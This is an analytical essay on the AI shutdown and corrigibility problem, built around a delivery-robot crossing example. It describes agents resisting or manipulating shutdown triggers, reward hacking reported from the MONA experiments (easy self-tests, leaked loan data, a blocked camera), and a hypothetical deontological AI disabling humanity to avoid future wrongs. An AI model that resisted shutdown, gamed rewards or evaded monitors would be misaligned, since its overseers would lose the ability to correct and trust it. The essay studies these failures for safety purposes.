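Utility indifference automatically adjusts the agent's score so that it expects the same total whether or not the trigger occurs. Armstrong (2010) introduced the idea in *Utility indifference*, using the example of an AI that people could destroy with explosives if it turned against them. If the AI valued exploding and not exploding equally, it would have no reason to seize the detonator. People using this method must be able to modify the AI's utility function, but they don't need to understand its goals.

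In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if someone does. The correction term f depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E is the expected value given what follows the vertical line. The first part of the term gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press, which removes the motive to prevent one. The second part subtracts the value it expects from shutting down, which removes the motive to cause a press. By the time the agent sees the press, it has already taken its first action and f is fixed, so it does best by shutting down.

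At the crossing, a trip without a pedestrian is worth 10 and one with a wait is worth 9, so the correction is 1. In the busy week, a trip with a wait is worth 8, so the correction rises to 2 without the designer changing anything.

### How indifference fails

An indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues describe one that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it would not accept even the smallest loss to do so, because if the machines failed to stop, the correction term would rise to offset the fall in U_S. Likewise, a robot with this correction would not give up a tenth of a point to maintain its brakes. A fixed reward for each completed wait does not have this flaw, because a robot that fails to stop gets no reward and incurs the penalty.

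The agent may also arrange for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction term raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 with the arm and builds it. A robot at the crossing could similarly attract pedestrians on trips when it had nothing valuable to deliver.

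Armstrong recommended tying indifference to an event whose probability nobody can change, such as a quantum measurement. One reason was that the correction uses averages over cases where the event happens and cases where it doesn't. If the agent learns that one kind of case is impossible, its average becomes zero divided by zero. A permanently locked gate would cause the same problem, because there would be no trips with a pedestrian to average.

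Even a perfectly indifferent agent may remove the trigger for some other reason. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an agent might find a use for the parts of its own shutdown button. Similarly, a robot that receives exactly 1 point for each wait will lock the gate if doing so also shortens its route enough to save more than 2 points.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference works under certain assumptions. The main one is that an agent acting as if no shutdown instruction would come still leaves people vigilant and able to shut down both it and any agents it has created. At the crossing, the equivalent assumption is that a robot with no interest in pedestrians would still leave the gate open.

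*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that the balance indifference requires is nearly impossible to achieve. It proposes an agent that would prefer that nobody press the button but recognises a duty not to interfere with it and a duty to comply. This design doesn't need the balance, but the agent still has a motive to prevent the press and will look for loopholes, so the designer has to define interference precisely.

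### Ignoring one path to the reward

Path-specific objectives remove the motive by changing how the agent evaluates its actions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops them for "delicate state", a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. An example is the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. The system can get more reward by making its users predictable than by finding what they like, and nobody wants to specify which preferences people should have.

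The method starts with a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. If arrows lead from the agent's action to some variable and on to its reward, the agent may have an instrumental control incentive, a reason to influence that variable as a means to reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by asking whether it would matter if the agent could choose its effect on that variable separately from its other effects. To remove the incentive, the designer calculates the reward in three steps:

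1. Choose a default action, such as leaving the gate alone.
2. Work out what the delicate variable would be under the default.
3. Calculate the reward for each possible action as if the variable had that value.

If the delicate variable is the number of pedestrians, which averages 5 under the default, the calculation counts five waits against the robot whatever it does and ignores the waits that locking the gate would prevent. Yielding is then worth 95, luring 94, and locking the gate and sounding the horn 93 each.

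The payoffs are the same as under the rule that makes the robot stop for absent people, but here the robot makes no pointless stops. If a footbridge already exists, the default for the next trip is an empty crossing. But the robot would have no reason to build the bridge itself, because the waits that the bridge saved would not be included in the calculation.

A robot with failed brakes would again leave the gate open. The calculation uses five pedestrians whether or not the gate is locked, so by that calculation locking it protects nobody. This happens because the method is meant to give the agent no incentive to control the delicate state, even to improve it.

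Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still change the delicate state as a side effect. They therefore assume the state is stable, meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do much harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A crossing with a gate is not stable in this sense. If locking the gate shortened the robot's route enough to save 3 points, locking would be worth 96, and the robot would shut everyone out without aiming to.

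The calculation also depends on a causal model of the environment. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot reveal the path-specific effects the method needs, except for effects over a single step. Even after testing the gate both locked and open on many days, a designer would still have to simulate what the robot would earn with the gate locked and people on the crossing.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

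Recent proposals try to avoid the balancing problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains the theorem by Thornley that motivates one of them. In the theorem, an agent can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results and not about what it did to the button. It follows that the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the results of staying on, and will cause the press if it prefers the results of shutting down.

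Thornley's response is to train agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent may prefer a productive hour to an idle one, but it has no preference between one hour and two. As Thorstad reports, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grids where they could delay their own shutdown and collect coins. They scored the agents on two measures:

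- Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length.
- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could collect in a game of that length.

The agents came close to the maximum on both. Thorstad objects that the second measure leaves out a loss. Even if a neutral agent could collect far more coins by delaying shutdown, it would still choose the short game half the time, and would count as fully useful either way. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

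The method would also need changes to work at the crossing. If the designer replaced the length of the game with the number of pedestrians, the robot would score highest on neutrality by making every number from 0 to 10 equally likely. It would then have a reason to keep people away from the crossing on some days and lure them there on others.

Thorstad also questions whether the motive to resist shutdown is as common as the theorem suggests. His dog would rather eat something it has found than drop it, but lets go when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. A request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would mind defying one. This is a good objection for an agent that has already received the request, but a weaker one for an agent that acts earlier to prevent the request, as the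 robot does when it locks the gate before the first trip.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the requirements that Soares and colleagues set out, including that any agents the system creates must also obey shutdown commands. It proves that meeting these requirements and benefiting people are logically independent, so an agent can do either without the other. It then presents a design that achieves both if people are reasonably vigilant. The same independence holds at the crossing, where a robot could have no motive to keep people away and still not benefit them.

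### Safe harbor agreements

American conservation officials have tried to cancel the motive to remove the trigger. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2015), many landowners in the Sandhills region of North Carolina had managed their pine forests in ways that suited red-cockaded woodpeckers, but some stopped because they feared that more birds would bring more restrictions. In 1995 the region became the first to offer safe harbor agreements, which assure owners who improve habitat that they will face no additional restrictions if woodpeckers move in.

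An owner still has to protect the habitat that woodpeckers were using when the agreement began. The North Carolina Longleaf Coalition calls these duties baseline responsibilities, and an owner whose land had no woodpeckers then has none. According to an Environmental Defense Fund handbook, owners may later develop their land even if an endangered species has since arrived. In 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service merged these agreements with a similar scheme under the name "conservation benefit agreement" (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2024).

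A safe harbor agreement waives the owner's duty to protect new woodpeckers instead of compensating the owner for it. This reduces the owner's expected loss from them to zero, so the owner no longer gains by cutting trees early. The waiver is reasonable for woodpeckers, because a bird is better off on land that the owner may one day clear than with nowhere to nest. At the crossing, however, the same waiver would allow the robot to drive into any pedestrians beyond the usual number.

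An agreement can also reward owners for things they would have done anyway. *Green Diamond Strikes Killer Agreement for Martens*, by the Californian campaign group EPIC, makes this complaint about a timber company's agreement to protect martens, which are small forest mammals. EPIC says that an existing plan for fish already required much of the promised protection, and that the area set aside has poor soil.

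The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP) reports that 91 Sandhills landowners had voluntarily enrolled 48,127 acres by May 2005, and that woodpecker agreements across all states covered more than half a million acres. Enrolment doesn't show that the agreements changed what owners did, because those who never planned to cut their timber early had the most to gain by signing.

*Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act* (Byl, 2019) gives the first estimates of a federal safe harbor programme's effect. Using data on individual parcels of land and two statistical methods, Byl found that participation was associated with a 7 to 13 percentage point fall in harvesting. This is fairly good evidence that the programme helped, but owners chose whether to join, so a comparison of this kind cannot fully account for what those who joined would have done otherwise.

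Byl's earlier dissertation, *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (2015), estimated that owners were 25% more likely to harvest mature pines if woodpeckers lived nearby, and described the programme's effect as modest. In its computer-based experiment, safe harbor worked better than strict regulation for both landowners and species. Strong financial incentives worked best of all, but weak ones had surprisingly little effect. The crossing model gives one possible reason, since a payment of 0.5 per wait does not change the robot's choice.

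## Is it safer to forbid actions than outcomes?

Forbidding an agent's own acts is safer in one respect than giving it a goal of preventing bad outcomes, because a ban gives the agent no reason to control what other people do. But a ban does not stop the robot from locking the gate. "Do not drive while someone is crossing" forbids an action, and a robot that obeys it still earns more by locking the gate (98) than by yielding (95).

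### Constraints and goals

Robert Nozick drew the distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who cares about rights could aim to minimize violations of them, but this goal may itself require a violation, such as punishing an innocent person to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several others. Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal. An agent under a side constraint against killing may not kill one person to prevent five other killings.

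Philip Pettit described a similar contrast between honouring a value and promoting it. A pacifist who refuses to fight honours peace, while someone who joins a war because it will prevent later wars promotes peace.

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), asked how side constraints could be rational. If killing is so bad, it seems odd to forbid a killing that would prevent five others. The most popular answer is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning they tell each agent what to do rather than rank states of the world. That may only restate the puzzle, but it matters less to a designer than to a moral philosopher, because the designer needs to know only how an agent will behave under each kind of rule.

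Suppose a second robot also makes ten trips a day over the crossing and never waits, so it drives through five people a day on average. The first robot might aim to minimise violations by anyone, losing 10 points for each. Or it might have a constraint against driving through anyone itself. The table shows how much the first robot gains by locking the gate instead of yielding. In the last column, the designer also gives it 1 point for each wait as compensation.

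| First robot's rule | No other robot | Second robot present | Second robot present, waits compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise violations by anyone | 3 | 53 | 48 |
| Never drive through anyone yourself | 3 | 3 | −2 |

The first robot can have two motives for locking the gate. One is to reduce violations, which is worth 50 points to the robot with the goal and nothing to the robot with the constraint. The other is to avoid the burden of complying, which is worth 3 points to both. Removing both motives therefore requires a constraint for the first and compensation for the second.

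Locking the gate might be right if the second robot would otherwise hit five people a day, but the goal also gives the first robot a reason to lock it when the danger is slight. If the second robot overlooked one pedestrian in 100, it would cause 0.05 violations a day. At 1,000 points per violation, preventing them would again be worth 50 points a day, and the first robot would have a similar reason to close all the other crossings in the city.

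### Harming nobody by having nobody

The goal "minimise harm to people" has the same fault on a larger scale. Total harm is the number of people multiplied by the average harm per person, so an agent can reduce it by making people safer or by reducing their number. Since every life includes some harm, only a world without people brings the total to zero. Killing everyone would also be a harm, but an agent that counted the harm all future generations would suffer might judge the killing to be the smaller harm.

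A constraint against harming people sets no target for how many people there should be. An agent that does nothing satisfies the constraint, whether the world contains eight billion people or none.

### Could constraints also lead to catastrophe?

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that constraints are less safe than this contrast suggests. Deontology is the family of moral theories that do not judge acts mainly by how good their consequences are. D'Alessandro assumes that designers could give a powerful AI any moral principles they chose, and asks whether a deontological AI would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

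Strict versions of deontology forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million, so many deontologists prefer a moderate version. On this view, the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, but not infinitely stronger. D'Alessandro derives a surprising conclusion from it:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
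2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a life, for the person who lives it, are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore, having children is wrong.

This adapts an argument by David Benatar but does not need his premise that most lives are very bad. The weak point is step 3, which a deontologist could limit to harms imposed on people who already exist.

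Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a related difficulty for deontologists, an argument that one should do as little as possible. Many everyday acts slightly change when couples conceive, and therefore who comes to exist. Whoever performs such an act partly causes all the harm in the resulting lives, whereas someone who does nothing only allows harm. D'Alessandro thinks Charlotte Unruh has answered this argument by holding that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act does not raise anyone's risk of suffering harm.

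An AI that thought it wrong to create people might just refuse to help and leave everyone else alone, as an agent-relative constraint seems to require. D'Alessandro describes two ways such an AI could still threaten people.

An AI that is forbidden certain actions might try to prevent its own future violations. Deontologists sometimes write constraints in the form "ensure that you do not kill innocent people", which covers later acts as well as present ones. Suppose the AI expects people to use it to settle other galaxies, and so to help create at least 10²³ new people whom it might wrong. If it wants to minimise its lifetime total of wrongs, it has a reason to kill or disable the 10¹⁰ or so people alive now. Several philosophers defend the principle that one should violate a few rights to avoid violating more later. Others would let an agent reduce its future wrongs only by permissible means,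 but D'Alessandro thinks an AI could conceivably count sterilising everyone without killing them as permissible.

Suppose a crossing robot sometimes overlooks pedestrians. The instruction "ensure that you never drive through anyone" gives it a reason to lock the gate, but "do not drive through anyone now" does not.

Alternatively, the AI might want other people to follow its rule. D'Alessandro cites Richard Chappell's argument that anyone who takes a constraint seriously should prefer a world in which fewer people break it. The AI could then try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might need to convince only a few powerful leaders. It could also acquire much of what civilisation depends on and refuse to sell it at affordable prices, so that fewer people could afford children. Neither plan requires killing or force. As with the locked gate, the AI would remove the people its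 rule was meant to protect without doing anything the rule forbids.

D'Alessandro finds similar dangers in two other kinds of deontology. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An AI that was certain of its own principles might dismiss all human objections as unreasonable. John Taurek held that the number of people who suffer a harm does not matter in itself. Some who agree would use a coin flip, weighted by the numbers, to choose between saving few people and saving many. If the choice were between losing everyone and losing half the population, this method would give a one in three chance of extinction.

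An obvious reply is to put absolute prohibitions above whatever theory the AI follows. *Absolutist AI* defends such prohibitions by arguing that designers may not know an advanced AI's goals, and that this ignorance is less dangerous if there are some means the AI would refuse to use for any goal. D'Alessandro objects that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such risks would forbid almost everything. A ban on risks above some threshold would allow the AI to act, but it would give the AI no way to judge which of two forbidden acts is worse if it had to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction.

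D'Alessandro also doubts whether an agent could follow both a theory that required it to campaign against having children and a safety rule that forbade the campaign. This objection is weaker, because giving the safety rule strict priority settles what the agent should do. Writing a safety rule that covers every dangerous plan is harder than ranking it above the theory.

Another reply is that the people who hold these theories don't try to end humanity. D'Alessandro agrees, and expects that most people would give up a moral theory if they learned it recommended extinction. But designers can't rely on an AI to show the same caution. In an online discussion of these ideas, D'Alessandro also agreed that powerful AI might exploit the literal wording of its rules in unpredictable ways, but stressed that how an agent applies a rule depends on more than the wording.

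D'Alessandro's argument shows that a plausible set of rules against harm does not guarantee safety. It does not show how likely a catastrophe is, and D'Alessandro does not claim that every set of moral rules is dangerous. The argument is strongest against rules that weigh harms against benefits or make the agent responsible for its whole future, and much weaker against a short list of things the agent must not do now.

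A designer who writes deontological rules for an AI must choose between versions of deontology. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a deontological agent. One article forbids murder, torture and coercion however bad the expected consequences of refusing, but another says that moderate deontologists may make exceptions in catastrophic circumstances. An agent that believed it was preventing a catastrophe could cite either article.

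### How far ahead the agent plans

A constraint leaves the robot's second motive, the burden of compliance, in place. That motive depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Locking the gate subtracts 2 points at once and saves an average of 0.5 per trip, so it is worthwhile only if the robot plans for more than four trips. The horn saves 0.4 per trip, so it is worthwhile only for more than five. The table shows the expected payoff over the trips the robot plans for, with a penalty large enough to stop it from driving through people.

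| Trips considered | Yields | Locks the gate | Sounds the horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 38 | 38 | 37.6 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 48 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 95 | 98 | 97 |

A robot that plans one trip at a time therefore yields, even though nobody has told it that gates and horns matter. A robot that considers all ten trips also yields if it gives each one less than about 0.77 times the weight of the one before.

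Limiting how far ahead an agent plans fails when removing the trigger benefits it quickly. If locking the gate subtracted only 0.4, the robot would gain from locking it on the first trip. If the robot could already see someone walking towards the gate, it would gain from locking it as long as that subtracted less than 1. The English hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances benefited within hours, so planning one day at a time would not have stopped them.

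Planning only a short way ahead also prevents useful preparation. Suppose that each violation subtracts 100 points, and that servicing the brakes subtracts 2 points once but lowers the chance of a violation by 0.01 on every trip. The service then saves 1 point per trip on average, or 10 over the day's ten trips. A robot that considers all ten trips has the brakes serviced, but a robot that considers only the next one does not.

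*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meant to keep the safety of short planning without giving up all the benefits of foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. MONA reinforces each step only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer may approve a step because it seems likely to be useful later, but the agent gains nothing from a long plan whose steps the overseer sees no reason to approve.

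They tested the method in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it at the end for passing its own tests, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries. With ordinary training, it learned to pass on information about applicants that it was not supposed to use.
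- In a grid game, an agent earned points by pushing boxes into a hole, while a camera was meant to end the game after the first box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view and then push in more boxes.

*MONA* largely prevented these strategies without requiring the overseer to recognise them as cheating. This is good evidence that removing the reward for a multi-step trick can stop an agent from learning it. But the tasks were small, and two had only two steps. The agent could not prevent a duty from arising in any of them, so applying the result to the crossing is an inference.

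The method does not prevent cheating that earns reward within a single step, and an agent may never learn a good long plan if the overseer cannot see the point of its early steps. At the crossing, an overseer could get the brakes serviced by giving more than 1 point of approval for it. But if the overseer considered locking the gate a safety measure and gave more than 1.5 points of approval for it, the robot would lock the gate after all. The overseer must also give approval before anyone sees the results. If the overseer waited until evening and rewarded whichever morning decisions had led to a high score, the robot would again gain from locking the gate.

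### How AI developers word their rules

Anthropic has written the strictest rules for its model Claude as limits on Claude's own actions, not as goals for it to promote. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and plays a part in training it, includes a short list of these hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude must never assist an attack with a biological weapon, but the constraint does not require it to do whatever would prevent such attacks.

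Two provisions bear on D'Alessandro's concerns. Claude should keep a hard constraint now even if it predicts that Anthropic will respond by retraining it to break one later, so preventing future violations doesn't justify a present one. The constraints also apply mainly to flagrant cases, in which Claude knows that it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. Claude should use its judgement about smaller risks, so the constraints don't ban every act that carries some risk, although the provision does not specify how likely "quite likely" is.

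According to the constitution, Claude can always satisfy all the hard constraints at once by refusing to act, but refusal may conflict with its other values, and refusing too often does harm of its own. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so the wording is evidence of what the company intends, not of what the model does.

OpenAI combines limits on actions with attention to results. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models should instead follow applicable instructions within limits it sets. An earlier Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also recommends that models control side effects and stay within bounds to reduce the impact of their mistakes.

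In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the values, minimising harm, means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

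The last value could count against the lock, which takes away people's choice of whether to cross. But applying such a value requires judgement, and the text may not give models much practice at it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several principles already settle the answers to many of the new version's added examples. Such examples do not show a model what to do in a hard case.

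Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, also forbids particular acts. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to a report in *THE Journal* that month, a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and was asking for comments, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

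Microsoft's clause about failing a task fits the coding agents that faced impossible tests, because they could not pass honestly. The crossing robot is different because it can obey its rule and still make all ten deliveries. The clause would help only if the robot, or whoever trains it, counted locking the gate as a way of working around the rule.

### What refusal cannot secure

An agent that can always refuse can obey any number of prohibitions, provided that doing nothing breaks none of them. Prohibitions on its own acts are therefore easy to combine, but they guarantee very little. A delivery robot that stayed in its depot all day would break no rule about pedestrians, and people could cross freely, but it would deliver nothing.

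Positive duties require the agent to act. A fire authority that refused every emergency call would start no fires, but it would leave people in burning buildings. Refusing also doesn't help a robot that is already rolling towards the crossing with failed brakes, because it keeps moving if it does nothing.

The same limit applies to a prohibition on locking the gate. Suppose the robot locks it by mistake, discovers the error and stops acting. It commits no further violation, but the gate stays locked. The robot also needs a duty to unlock the gate so that people can cross again.
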